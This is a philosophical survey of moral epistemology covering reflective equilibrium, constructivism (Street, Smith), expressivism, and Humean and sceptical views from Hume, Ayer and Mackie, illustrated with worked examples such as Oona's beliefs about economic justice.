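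5. Bring in background theories and the arguments for rival principles, and revise anything that conflicts with them, or the theories themselves.
6. Repeat until nothing needs changing.

You may never reach equilibrium, and a new argument can always send you back to revising your beliefs. The method also doesn't specify which side of a conflict to revise. If only the conflicts you notice count, you could reach equilibrium by not looking for any. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* therefore treats a contradiction as a reason to revise your beliefs whether or not you have noticed it.

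The judgments that survive step 2 are considered judgments. Rawls excluded judgments people make when they are ill-informed, upset or frightened, when they stand to gain from the answer, or when they aren't confident. Each exclusion has critics. Outrage may sometimes help people recognize a serious wrong. Ignoring people with a personal stake would mean ignoring what the oppressed think about oppression. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson takes this last objection from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath.

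The requirement of confidence is perhaps the hardest to defend. In a slightly simplified version of Knight's example, two principles give conflicting verdicts on ten cases. You are certain that the first principle is right about one case, but lean towards the second in the other nine. If only confident judgments count, the first principle is favoured, although the second may describe your views better. In an entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Knight adds the case of someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. The requirement would exclude the judgments that might have led this person to better views.

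One solution is to drop the filter and treat beliefs about which judgments to trust as background theories, which people can revise like their other beliefs. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also argues that the method is more plausible without Rawls's filter. This seems right, since a person who learns that anger has misled them can still discount what they thought when they were angry.

### Oona's beliefs about economic justice

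Kauppinen and Hirvelä work through the example of Oona, who wants to know what makes a society's distribution of wealth just. She starts with six beliefs:

- (A) Hard work deserves a reward.
- (B) Taxes on people and companies should provide a good life for everyone.
- (C) Your chances in life shouldn't depend on who your parents are.
- (D) Respecting people means leaving their economic choices alone, unless they choose to harm others.
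- (E) Nobody should have to suffer poverty when there is enough for everyone.
- (F) The current economic system of the United States is unjust.

After listening to some podcasts on ethics, she narrows the possible principles down to two. The utilitarian one is that a just society distributes its resources to produce as much well-being as possible over time, which requires moving money from the rich to the poor. The other, which is close to Rawls's view, requires that everyone have fair and equal access to social advantages and keep what they deserve under rules that do the most for the worst off.

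She also has three relevant background beliefs:

- Earlier causes determine everything people do, so nobody is morally responsible.
- Calm reflection tends to lead people towards moral truth, but the truths of metaphysics are beyond human reason.
- When the rich give to the poor, the poor gain more well-being than the rich lose.

Oona first sets aside F, because she might believe it only out of envy or because she doesn't really understand how the economy works. Both principles explain C (parents) and E (poverty), so neither belief helps her choose between the principles.

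The utilitarian principle explains B (taxes), given that the poor gain more than the rich lose. It conflicts with A (hard work) and D (respect), because ignoring what people deserve or have a right to might sometimes produce more well-being. But if nobody is responsible for what they do, it is hard to see how anyone deserves a reward, so Oona already has a reason to doubt A, and perhaps D. She could give up both and have a simple, coherent view.

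The Rawlsian principle lets Oona keep more of her beliefs. It explains A, if rewarding hard work benefits the worst off. It fits D fairly well, though it allows some extra interference to keep opportunities equal. It doesn't support all of B, because it guarantees people a good start but not a good life. Oona can accept that, since she doesn't see why hard-working people should pay for others to spend their lives surfing.

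Oona's belief that nobody is responsible still counts against A and D, but she trusts her moral views more than her metaphysics, so she is willing to revise the metaphysics. She then comes across the argument that people can be entitled to things they don't deserve, as a lottery winner is entitled to the prize. This makes the conflict less serious, and she replaces "deserve" with "are entitled to" in the Rawlsian principle.

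| Belief | What becomes of it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A (hard work) | Hard work entitles people to a reward | Entitlement doesn't require desert |
| B (taxes) | Taxes should pay for education and healthcare | The principle promises only a good start |
| C (parents) | Unchanged | The principle explains it |
| D (respect) | Interference is also acceptable when inequality undermines fair opportunity | The principle requires fair access |
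| E (poverty) | Nobody should suffer poverty when there is plenty, unless it results from their free choices | The principle lets people end up poor through their own choices |
| F (US economy) | Set aside | She doesn't trust her reasons for it |

Oona may not be finished. Her new version of E makes an exception for people who are poor because of their free choices. If nobody is responsible for their choices, it is unclear why it should matter that their poverty resulted from them, and talking about entitlement doesn't help. She has to change her mind about responsibility, not just reword A.

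A lot also depends on how much she trusts ethics compared with metaphysics. Someone with the same six beliefs but the opposite priorities might have become a utilitarian.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

If Oona had only looked for principles to match her six beliefs, with small corrections, she would have been seeking narrow reflective equilibrium. This can still change a person's mind, as in an example Daniels gives in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Many people think at first that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everybody ages, whereas people don't change race. A rule that treats the old differently from the young throughout everyone's life need not leave anyone worse off than others over a lifetime. Some people conclude that rationing by age might be acceptable in some conditions.

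But a utilitarian, a follower of Kant and a libertarian could each reach a narrow equilibrium, with no way to choose between the three equilibria. Wide reflective equilibrium requires people to consider the rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and the relevant background theories. Taken literally, this is impossible, because theories about the person depend on other theories, which depend on still others. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* suggests that Daniels has included all of philosophy.

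Rawls compared his theory with only a few familiar rivals, and he said this comparison came closer to the ideal without reaching it. McPherson doubts that ordinary people should imitate an ideal thinker at all. A perfect chess player could examine every possible continuation, but an average player who tried to do this would play worse than usual. This is a good objection to trying to consider everything, but a weaker one to what Rawls did, which is more like considering the three or four most promising moves.

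### Independent support for background theories

Background theories are supposed to give a principle more support than it gets from matching someone's moral judgments. Daniels therefore requires the theories to have some support of their own. Knight's encyclopedia entry gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose you are convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and you accept a principle to that effect. You then add the theories that people should be badly off only through their own choices and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these support your principle. But if your only reason for thinking that nobody is responsible is your conviction that nobody should be very badly off, the theories give the principle no support beyond that conviction.

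Oona's belief that the poor gain more than the rich lose passes this test. An extra hundred dollars might keep a poor family's heating on, while a rich family might not notice it. She can know this without having any view about justice.

Daniels compares the requirement to the way scientists distinguish laws from coincidences. All the coins in your pocket may be silver, but no law of nature makes them so. One sign of this is that nothing else we know about coins or pockets would lead us to expect it. Similarly, a moral principle might fit all your judgments by accident, but this is less likely if a theory with separate support also backs the principle.

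DePaul thinks the requirement is unnecessary, because anyone who invented background theories to suit their moral judgments wouldn't be following the method. But people can invent theories this way without realizing it. D. W. Haslett objects that the requirement encourages people to keep some judgments in reserve to use later in support of a background theory. Knight replies that if a judgment supports the principle, it already counts as support for it, and nobody may save it for later.

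It is less clear how strict the requirement should be. Knight's version forbids any overlap between the judgments that support the principles and those that support the theories. Daniels asked only that "interesting, nontrivial portions" of the two sets be separate. His version seems more realistic, since a belief as general as "people deserve respect" probably affects both sets.

### Whether starting judgments keep any priority

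Elgin thinks that people's initial beliefs should have an advantage over those they acquire later. People can make almost any set of beliefs fit together by ignoring whatever counts against it, so something they already had reason to believe has to anchor the set. On this view, Oona may weaken her belief about taxes only because thinking about the surfers gave her a reason to.

DePaul worries about tying people to their original opinions. In what he calls the conservative version of the method, a person's initial degrees of commitment settle every revision, so a machine could make the revisions. This version assumes that we know as much about morality when we start as we ever will. DePaul's radical version allows a person to abandon even firm convictions, as a convert to the ideas of Marx or Nietzsche might. The change does not have to come from an argument. Knight suggests that a white middle-class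 man might correct for the limits of his own experience by watching a film about the daily lives of black working-class women.

Elgin and DePaul disagree less than they seem to, because Elgin agrees that a new idea can displace an old conviction. They differ mainly when the old and new beliefs seem equally plausible, in which case Elgin would favour the old one. Favouring the old belief would stop people from changing their minds after every persuasive film, but it would also give the neo-Nazi's convictions a small, undeserved advantage.

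### The facts that the method lets in

Wide reflective equilibrium combines reflection with knowledge about the world. According to Samuel Freeman, whom Knight quotes, Rawls "went to great lengths" to make his principles fit psychology, biology, evolutionary theory, economics and other sciences. Psychology helps show whether people could go on living by a principle, which Rawls made a condition of accepting it. Economics helps show what a principle requires in practice, for instance whether rewarding hard work benefits the worst off. Some philosophers also consult the public. For a study of disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response.

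Theories of the person are partly descriptive and partly moral. Rawls relied on the descriptive claim that people can form and revise their own ideas of a good life, but also on the idea that they are free and equal, which isn't only descriptive. Daniels thinks that Rawls's background theories have to contain moral beliefs. If they were completely non-moral, Rawls would be trying to give morality a foundation outside itself.

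Under this method, facts alone cannot establish a moral principle. If taxing the rich benefits the poor more than it harms the rich, that is a reason to do it only if one also accepts a moral claim, such as that well-being matters. Freeman says the method excludes justifying moral principles purely on factual, linguistic or metaphysical grounds. Its followers can therefore accept Hume's Law and still change their minds about justice when they learn new economic facts.

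Cohen thought that this still gives facts too large a role. Daniels reports Cohen's view that we should find out what justice itself requires by setting empirical facts aside and seeking a narrow equilibrium among our intuitions about justice. Cohen could say that Oona's revised belief about hard work is only a sensible rule for running an economy, since it depends on whether rewards help the worst off. The distinction between such rules and justice itself is worth making. But a narrow equilibrium leaves out much of the criticism that might correct a person's intuitions, so Cohen would need some way to include that criticism.

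### What the method is for

Rawls sometimes described the method as a way of studying people's moral outlooks. In a lecture published in 1974, he proposed putting aside the question of moral truth and called the inquiry "a kind of psychology". A linguist can similarly work out a language's grammar from the sentences its speakers find acceptable. But the linguist doesn't ask whether they should have had a different grammar, whereas people do ask whether they should have different moral views. Daniels, in *On some methods of ethics and linguistics*, concludes that describing a person's moral competence is not the main task of moral philosophy. McPherson adds that most moral philosophers would be indignant to hear that they were only exploring their own minds.

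T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, treats the method as a way of deciding what to believe. This fits Oona better, because she wants to know what is just, not merely what she thinks is just. Scanlon doesn't claim that everyone who follows the method conscientiously is justified in accepting the result. Whether coherence can justify a belief at all is a further question. Kauppinen and Hirvelä doubt that even the best version of the method guarantees justification.

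They suggest that the method is better suited to gaining moral understanding. You might know that it is wrong to bomb innocent civilians even if your principles imply it is permissible. But you wouldn't understand why it is wrong, or be able to say what would have to change for it to be permissible. Someone whose principles and judgments fit together can do both, and can explain their reasons to others.

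Being able to defend a belief is different from persuading everyone of it. Galileo had good reason to believe there were mountains on the moon, though he couldn't convince Cremonini, who refused to look through the telescope. A cult leader may convince all her followers without giving them any good reason to believe her.

Understanding is in one way a more modest aim than knowledge, because people plausibly need something like this method to achieve it. But understanding still requires truth. If Oona's principle is false, she understands her own view of justice and can explain it well, but she doesn't understand justice. Kauppinen and Hirvelä accept this, and claim only that no other feasible method does better.

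### The charge that the method is empty

People who follow the method are supposed to consider every reasonable argument, so they can accept almost any criticism without giving up the method. Peter Singer called it "close to vacuous". The philosopher Joseph Raz complained that it is not a method at all and just returns us to the usual arguments about the merits of different theories.

McPherson illustrates the problem with an argument by the American psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene holds that the psychological origins of certain moral judgments discredit them, particularly judgments that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Anyone following the method has to consider this argument and, if they accept it, stop relying on those judgments. A defender can say that the method has room for Greene's criticism, but McPherson objects that it doesn't help anyone decide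 whether Greene is right.

Scanlon concedes most of the charge. He says that in its widest form, the method becomes the "truism" that we should consider the arguments for all possible views on their merits. But he thinks it still rules out deciding in advance that certain judgments or principles are justified on some other basis, and excluding a class of considered judgments from the start.

Singer himself once suggested, against the second rule, that we might do best to forget all our particular moral judgments and start again from principles as close to self-evident as we can find. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think this would be irresponsible, because principles that seem true in the abstract can have abhorrent consequences, and someone who had set aside all judgments about cases would have no way to notice. Whoever is right, this is a real disagreement about how to do moral philosophy, so the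 method can't be completely empty.

Scanlon also claims that the method has no real alternatives, because its followers can incorporate any apparent ones. McPherson replies that they can do so only in a weak sense. Oona could give special weight to self-evident principles if she happened to trust them more than her other beliefs, but Sidgwick thought that they deserve special weight whether or not she trusts them. If these are different views, as they seem to be, then the method has real rivals, and its defenders have to show that it is better.

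## The view that careful reflection makes moral claims true

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or would think about them, so a person's views about justice could fit together perfectly after reflection and still be false. Constructivists deny this. They hold that moral truth is what follows from a person's values once she has thought them through, so she cannot complete that reflection and still be wrong.

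On this view, a moral mistake is a little like a mistake in fiction. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in the first Sherlock Holmes novel and in the leg in the second. The second book was wrong only because it conflicted with the first, since there was no real Watson to describe incorrectly. Similarly, a constructivist can say that Oona is mistaken about justice if her judgment conflicts with the facts and the rest of what she values.

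According to Schwartz and Velasco (2019), the basic idea is that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. Normative claims are claims about what people ought to do or have reason to do. On this view, people can still make mistakes when they reflect. Conan Doyle overlooked the shoulder, and Oona may overlook something that follows from her own values, especially if she stops after a few podcasts. But contrary to the isolation objection, she can't reflect perfectly and still get the wrong answer.

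### What valuing commits a person to

The philosopher Sharon Street set out the best-known version of the view, which she calls Humean constructivism, in papers from 2008, 2010 and 2012. It appeals to her partly because it is compatible with evolution having influenced people's values. Street (2006) argued in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* that realists cannot satisfactorily explain this influence.

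Philosophers often define constructivism by a procedure, such as Rawls's imagined choice of principles. But Rawls designed that choice to treat people as free and equal, so it can't explain why freedom and equality matter. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, proposes starting instead from the practical standpoint, the point of view of anyone who takes some things to be good or bad, or to count for or against doing something. On her view, a claim about your reasons is true if it follows from your own standpoint, given the facts.

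To value something, for Street, is to judge that you have reason to promote it. That is more than wanting it, since you can crave a cigarette without thinking you have any reason to smoke one. Her main example of what valuing commits you to is a trip to Rome. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy course, breaks her reasoning into steps, which in plainer words are these:

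1. Suppose you judge that you have conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and that a plane is the only way to do it. You can't, with both judgments clearly in mind, also judge that you have no reason at all to get on a plane.
2. So if a plane really is the only way, you have a reason to get on one by your own lights, even if you wrongly believe there is a fast train.
3. What you have reason to do by your own lights, you have reason to do.
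4. So you have a reason to get on a plane.

The first step describes what it is to value something, rather than giving advice. Someone who sincerely said they saw no reason to board the plane would be showing that they didn't really think they had to get to Rome. Street therefore thinks she can say what people's values commit them to from that description alone, without assuming that anything in particular is valuable.

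The third step is harder to defend in this way. Suppose you judge that your brother has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and that he can only go by plane. Then, by *your* lights, he has a reason to board a plane. It doesn't follow that he really has one, because he may have no reason to go to Rome. *Applications in Metaethics* uses such cases to argue that the move from "by your lights" to "really" needs support from a further intuition about reasons, even when the judgment is about yourself.

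Street could reply that people's reasons depend on their own values, so your opinions about your brother don't give him any. But that is the claim in dispute. A realist can agree with everything Street says about valuing and still deny that valuing makes anything true. A description of valuing therefore isn't enough to establish constructivism, though the objection doesn't refute it.

A second difficulty comes up when a person's values conflict. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Street answers that the judgment that is more deeply Beth's should take priority, and that a judgment's depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other values. On this view, Beth presumably should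 not eat the chili.

That is clearly the right verdict about Beth, but the rule behind it is harder to accept in Knight's example of a person with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality. A realist can say that the pull might be this person's best insight, but on Street's rule it will normally lose to the commitments, because they are stronger and more central. Street defends the rule by saying that the question is about this agent's reasons, and that the agent should, in an important sense, be identified with their deepest values. *Applications in Metaethics* objects that this too is a substantive claim about where reasons come from, which nobody could derive from what valuing is.

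### Whether everyone's values would converge

The Rome argument implies that you should take the means to your ends, but it doesn't settle which ends you should have. Street accepts this. She thinks no particular moral conclusion follows from the standpoint of every possible valuer. Kantian constructivists such as Korsgaard disagree and hold that moral obligations bind all rational beings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains.

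Her reason is that you can question any of your values, but only by relying on other values. You can ask whether your promise about the dog matters more than a holiday, and answer by thinking about your friend, the dog and how you want to live. If you try to step back from all your values at once and ask which ones to have, nothing is left that could count in favour of any answer. So everybody has to start with the values they got from evolution, their upbringing and the accidents of their lives. Most of us would find that we have reason not to neglect the dog, because human beings happen to share many of these values.

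The Australian philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what you have reason to do is what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational. For Smith, being fully rational means having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and having deliberated well. Good deliberation includes making your desires more coherent, a process he modelled on reflective equilibrium. For example, if you want to help your sister, your neighbour and a stranger with a flat tyre, you may come to want to help people in general, a desire that makes sense of the other three. This new desire could also lead you to drop one that doesn't fit.

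The question is what your fully rational self would want for you as you actually are, because you may need to act differently from how that self would act. Smith discusses a squash player who is furious after losing badly. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But the actual player might hit the winner with the racket if he got that close, so his rational self would want him to leave the court.

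So far, this allows people to have quite different reasons. But Smith thought that when two people argue about whether there is reason to keep a promise, they are disagreeing about one thing, not each reporting what follows from their own desires. He concluded that claims about reasons presuppose that all fully rational agents would want the same things to happen in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, there are no reasons of the kind people think they are arguing about.

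Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument has already produced a good deal of agreement, for example about slavery, and that persistent disagreements often have explanations such as deference to religious authority. This is some evidence, but it comes from human beings, who start out fairly similar, so it can't show much about every possible rational agent. Smith later tried to derive duties to help and not to interfere from what it is to be an agent, which would make convergence less uncertain.

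Smith's view makes better sense than Street's of moral arguments between people with different values. But it is riskier, because if agents' desires would not converge, Smith has to say that none of them have reasons, whereas Street can still say that each of them does. Smith's view also brings back some of the worry about whether reflection is reliable, since your own best reflection might not lead you to the desires that all fully rational agents would share.

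### Agents who are coherent but strange

The philosopher Allan Gibbard described an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula knows all the relevant facts and never contradicts himself. Smith has to say that Caligula has reasoned badly somewhere, but it is hard to say where. If coherence means having general desires that make sense of particular ones, Caligula is more coherent than most of us, since a single desire explains everything he does.

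Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonizing operation on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows the operation will hurt as much as on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a person's reasons come only from what they care about.

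Street replied in 2009 that both characters seem less troubling once we imagine them in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her two ways of filling in the story about Tuesdays. On the first, the man's indifference ends at midnight on Monday, and he then bitterly regrets scheduling the operation. On Monday he plots to keep himself from escaping the hospital, and on Tuesday he tries to escape. He is hardly coherent, since it is almost as if another agent took over his body once a week.

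On the second, the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't mind the pain when Tuesday comes either. He feels it with the detachment of a Buddhist monk standing on hot coals. Since he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, it seems quite sensible for him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preference is about suffering, and Tuesdays happen to be the days when he doesn't suffer. The paper tests whether he cares about the day itself by giving him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he chooses the Tuesday, a machine will convince him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain. Choosing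 the Wednesday would show that he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing the Tuesday would make him seem as irrational as before.

This seems right. Street made the man look reasonable by giving him a motive that everyone shares. She could still say that someone who picks Tuesday is acting on his reasons, and that our shock only shows how much we care about our own suffering. That would be consistent, but it conflicts with most people's very firm judgment that he has failed to appreciate something about agony, not merely that he differs from them.

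Street's answer about Caligula is more successful. A real tyrant usually wants admiration, fears being alone, and is fond of somebody. His cruelty is then likely to conflict with other things he values, so he may well have reason to stop, even if he never realizes it. Gibbard's Caligula has no such values. He resembles an alien more than a man, so it is less surprising that nothing we could say would give him a reason to change. Our own values would still give us excellent reasons to lock him up.

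Street concedes that Caligula would be making no mistake. If his values are as Gibbard describes, he ought to torture people, as far as his own reasons go. This is a larger concession than Huemer had to make about the consistent neo-Nazi, because Huemer can at least call the neo-Nazi's belief false. Street can't say this about an agent whose values, together with the facts, support genocide. She can say that actual neo-Nazis have false beliefs about the people they hate, and probably care about things that their politics would destroy. That may well cover all the real cases, but it makes the wrongness of what they do, as far as their own reasons go, depend on their psychology.

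According to *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of replies to Parfit, he argued that if there are no objective normative truths, nothing matters. In her contribution, "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", Street agrees that nothing matters independently of anyone's valuing it, but thinks that things can still matter to us. If you stopped believing in independent moral truths, you would presumably still want someone to feed your dog. Parfit would say that continuing to care doesn't show that you have any reason to.

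### Why calm, informed reflection should count

Constructivists usually decide what is good or right by asking what follows from a person's values given the facts, or what she would want if she were fully rational, rather than what she happens to want. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what entitles them to idealize in this way.

A realist has a good reason to prefer calm, informed moral judgments, because they are more likely to track the truth. If there is nothing to track, it is unclear why they are better than hasty or ignorant ones. Similarly, it makes sense to check your watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on your watch, and a flat battery could make it wrong. If the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch would always be right, and there would be no point in changing the battery.

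Constructivists can't easily appeal to what people actually want instead. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, although they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. It is hard to believe that this marriage is good for her because she wants it. But if constructivists consult her informed desires merely because these give more believable answers, Enoch thinks they are rigging their theory to fit truths they deny exist. He also considers the suggestion that we already treat informed desires as more authoritative in everyday life, but replies that we do so because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is something independent to find out. He allows that a theory might escape the objection if it were openly meant to revise our ordinary ideas about value.

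Sobel's reply, which is mainly about what is good for a person, uses the example of a careful test of which ice cream you like best. The testers might make sure that you are equally hungry each time, change the order of the flavours, and check that you haven't just brushed your teeth. They are trying to let you find out what each flavour tastes like, which is a fact independent of what you like, though not a fact about value. They aren't trying to track a fact about your favourite flavour that is independent of what you like. Similarly, the woman wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Learning what it would be like gives her desires that respond to the marriage as it is, and these have a better claim to be what she really wants.

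This is a good answer, though it justifies less than constructivists need. It explains why information matters, but not why people should be calm or have coherent desires. Anger may give people a false picture of their options, but a furious person can see perfectly well what revenge would be like. Someone like Caligula may have a very accurate idea of what torture is like and still want to torture people. Sobel also pointed out in earlier work that nobody could have complete information of this kind. For example, you can't compare all the first kisses you might have had, because after a few you can no longer experience a first kiss.

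*Normative Reasons* answers Enoch with an analogy to colour. Suppose that being red is just looking red to people. We can still discount how a shirt looks under a yellow street lamp. Talk about colour requires only that things can sometimes look different from how they are, and talk about reasons may require only something similar. The analogy shows that idealizing isn't absurd for a constructivist. But people could have chosen lamplight as the standard for colours without making a mistake, and few would say the same about choosing drunkenness as the standard for morals. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel, and answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

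Street can also reply, at least about facts, that the standard comes from your own values. If you value getting to Rome, you are already committed to caring about what will actually get you there. Calmness could count for the same reason if, like most people, you don't want to act on what you think when you are angry. Someone who trusts only what he feels in a rage would have no such reason to calm down.

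### Expressivism

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold a related view, expressivism, on which someone who says that torture is wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval or a plan for how to live, rather than describing a fact. Reflection helps people make their attitudes more consistent, for instance when they notice that they condemn in strangers what they excuse in friends. Expressivists can still call moral claims true, because on their view saying that it is true that torture is wrong is roughly the same as saying that torture is wrong. They can even say that torture would be wrong if everyone approved of it, because this expresses disapproval of torture in that imagined situation too. Blackburn calls this earning the right to talk of moral truth.

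An expressivist can therefore say flatly that Caligula has reason to stop, while Street can't. But the expressivist is then taking a stand against Caligula, not pointing out anything he has overlooked.

Street's view is closer to expressivism than it first appears. She denies that normative judgments are beliefs, because by their nature they motivate people. *Applications in Metaethics* points out that this makes it hard to see how they could be knowledge, if knowledge requires belief, and suggests that she call them an unusual kind of belief instead. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure defends a version of Humean constructivism with a coherentist component, partly to show that such a view can treat moral judgments as beliefs.

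Expressivists also need to explain what people mean when they say "I might be wrong about this." Blackburn answers that they mean they might change their minds if they were better informed, more sensitive or more consistent. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this leaves no room for someone to wonder whether the attitudes that would survive every such improvement are mistaken. Blackburn could reply that there is nothing to wonder about, but a person who has just learned how coherent Caligula is may find it easy to wonder whether such attitudes are mistaken.

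## The view that reason alone cannot supply moral knowledge

Blackburn's expressivism owes a great deal to Hume, who argued that people get their moral opinions from feeling and could not get them from reason alone. Some philosophers who accept this think that experience can support moral beliefs where reason can't, while others think that nothing can, because there is nothing to know in ethics.

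### Hume's case against reason

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section of the *Treatise* that ends with the remark about "is" and "ought", Hume begins with the claim that moral opinions move people to act, for instance when they keep promises they would rather break. He thinks reason by itself never moves anyone. You can work out by reason that there is cake in the kitchen, but you will get some only if you want it. He concludes that moral opinions can't come from reason alone.

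The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* turns this into an argument against moral knowledge:

1. If moral knowledge is possible, some moral judgments are beliefs.
2. Moral judgments necessarily give people some motivation to act, even without the help of a desire they already have.
3. Beliefs can never do this.
4. So moral judgments aren't beliefs, and moral knowledge is impossible.

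Philosophers have attacked every premise. Someone who is severely depressed may judge that she ought to phone her mother yet feel no inclination to, so step 2 seems false. Learning that a stranger is in danger also seems to move some people directly, which would count against step 3. A follower of Hume will say that these people must already have cared about strangers. Perhaps they did, but he can say the same about anyone who acts on any belief, so it is hard to see what would count as evidence against him.

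Hume's other argument is about what reason can discover. He thinks reason can only compare ideas, as in geometry, or infer matters of fact, as when you see smoke and infer a fire. If reason discovered that an act was wrong, the wrongness would have to be either a relation between things or a fact that someone could infer.

Hume uses the example of an oak and its sapling to argue that wrongness isn't a relation. The oak drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops the oak and kills it. A child who murders a parent stands in the same relations to the victim, since the parent caused the child to exist and the child caused the parent to die. Nobody blames the sapling, though everyone thinks the murder is horrible, so Hume concludes that the wrongness of the murder doesn't consist in those relations.

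The obvious objection is that the sapling had no choice. Hume answers that the murderer's choice is only the cause of the killing, just as the laws of nature are the cause of the oak's death, and that the relations between killer and victim are the same in both cases. This is unconvincing because the murderer knows who the victim is and intends that person's death. Those are also relations between killer and victim, and they are absent in the sapling's case.

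Hume had a stricter idea of what reason could grasp with certainty. He listed four relations (resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number) and challenged anyone who believed in a further, moral relation to say what it was. Ross could answer that having made a promise to someone is such a relation, and that it gives the promiser a duty to that person. But Hume also wanted proof that such a relation would influence every rational being, however different from us. Kant and Gewirth tried to provide something like this proof, but Ross did not.

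Hume then argues that wrongness isn't a matter of fact either. However you examine a wilful murder, he says, you find only passions, motives, intentions and thoughts. You don't find the vice until you look at yourself and notice that you disapprove. He compares vice to colours and sounds, which the scientists of his day located in the mind of the perceiver. An intuitionist can reply that you won't find validity among the words of a proof either, yet reason can tell whether the proof is valid.

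Hume concludes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". But he counts a feeling about someone's character as moral only if it comes from considering the character in general, apart from one's own interests. Similarly, you may dislike an enemy's singing because he is your enemy, but a person with a good ear can set that aside and admit that he sings well. Reflection is therefore important on Hume's view, but it can only correct and direct feelings, so a being with no feelings could never reach a moral opinion by reflecting.

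### If there is nothing to know

Hume wrote that when you call an act vicious, you mean only that your nature makes you feel blame when you think about it. That would make moral knowledge possible but rather easy to get. If a neo-Nazi feels approval when he thinks about genocide, he would be saying something true when he calls it virtuous.

The philosopher A. J. Ayer avoided this result in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that a synthetic claim has meaning only if experience could count for or against it, and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he rejected synthetic a priori knowledge throughout his career. Ayer agreed with Moore that "stealing is wrong" doesn't mean "most people disapprove of stealing", which experience could count for or against, because a person can say without contradiction that most people disapprove of something that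 isn't wrong.

Ayer also rejected the appeal to intuition, because what seems certain to one person may seem false to another, and intuitionists have no test to decide between them. People who disagree about whether it is raining can look out of the window. If their moral intuitions conflict, each can say that they simply know, but this shows only something about their psychology, not who is right.

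He concluded that moral words add nothing to what a sentence states. If I tell you "You acted wrongly in stealing that money", I state only that you stole it. The word "wrongly" expresses my disapproval, as a tone of horror might. Expressing a feeling is different from reporting one. A person who shouts "Ouch!" is not claiming to be in pain, so nobody can reply "That's false."

Ayer accepted the consequence that people never really argue about values. He thought that when they seem to, they are arguing about someone's motives or an action's effects, in the hope that agreeing on the facts will lead them to feel the same way. They can also point out that a person who condemns all acts of a certain kind must, to be consistent, condemn any particular act of that kind. Ayer thought that two people who agreed on all the facts but still held different basic principles could only praise or abuse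 each other.

Ayer's theory has two well-known problems. His principle about meaning seems to fail its own test, since it is neither true by definition nor something that experience could confirm. The British philosopher Peter Geach raised the other problem in the 1960s. You can say "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying, so "wrong" isn't expressing disapproval there. But if you add "Lying is wrong", it follows that getting your brother to lie is wrong, and this could hardly follow if "wrong" had changed its meaning between the two sentences. Later expressivists have worked hard on this problem. Neither problem removes Ayer's complaint about conflicting intuitions, which doesn't depend on his theory of meaning.

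The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that moral claims can be true or false, and that they are false. *Epistemology Moral* (2014) describes the sceptical position that there are no moral facts and that, even if there were, people could not discover them. Mackie argued for both claims in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that an objective value would give everyone who knew about it a reason to act, whatever they wanted, and that nothing else in the universe is like that. People would need a special faculty to detect such a value, because sight, hearing, introspection and ordinary inference don't seem to be enough.

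Intuitionists can answer, as Ewing and Ross did, that people rely on the same kind of insight in logic and mathematics. Mackie took this reply seriously, but he hoped that philosophers could explain such knowledge through ordinary experience, and he was prepared to be sceptical about anything they couldn't explain. So the reply works only against people who are more confident about mathematics than about his theory of knowledge, which is probably most people.

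Williamson (2022) argues in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* that recognizing wrongness takes no special faculty. Suppose you learn from reliable news reports that somebody has poisoned Alex. You judge that the poisoning was premeditated and that it was wrong. You don't reason step by step to either judgment, but you could support both by citing the circumstances. People can recognize giraffes, rudeness and careless driving in much the same way. Calling this skill "intuition" makes it sound mysterious only when the subject is morality.

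A sceptic can point out that people who learn to recognize premeditation can check their guesses against confessions and receipts for poison, while it is less clear what they could check a judgment of wrongness against. Williamson also assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral truths, and so answers only the second part of Mackie's case.
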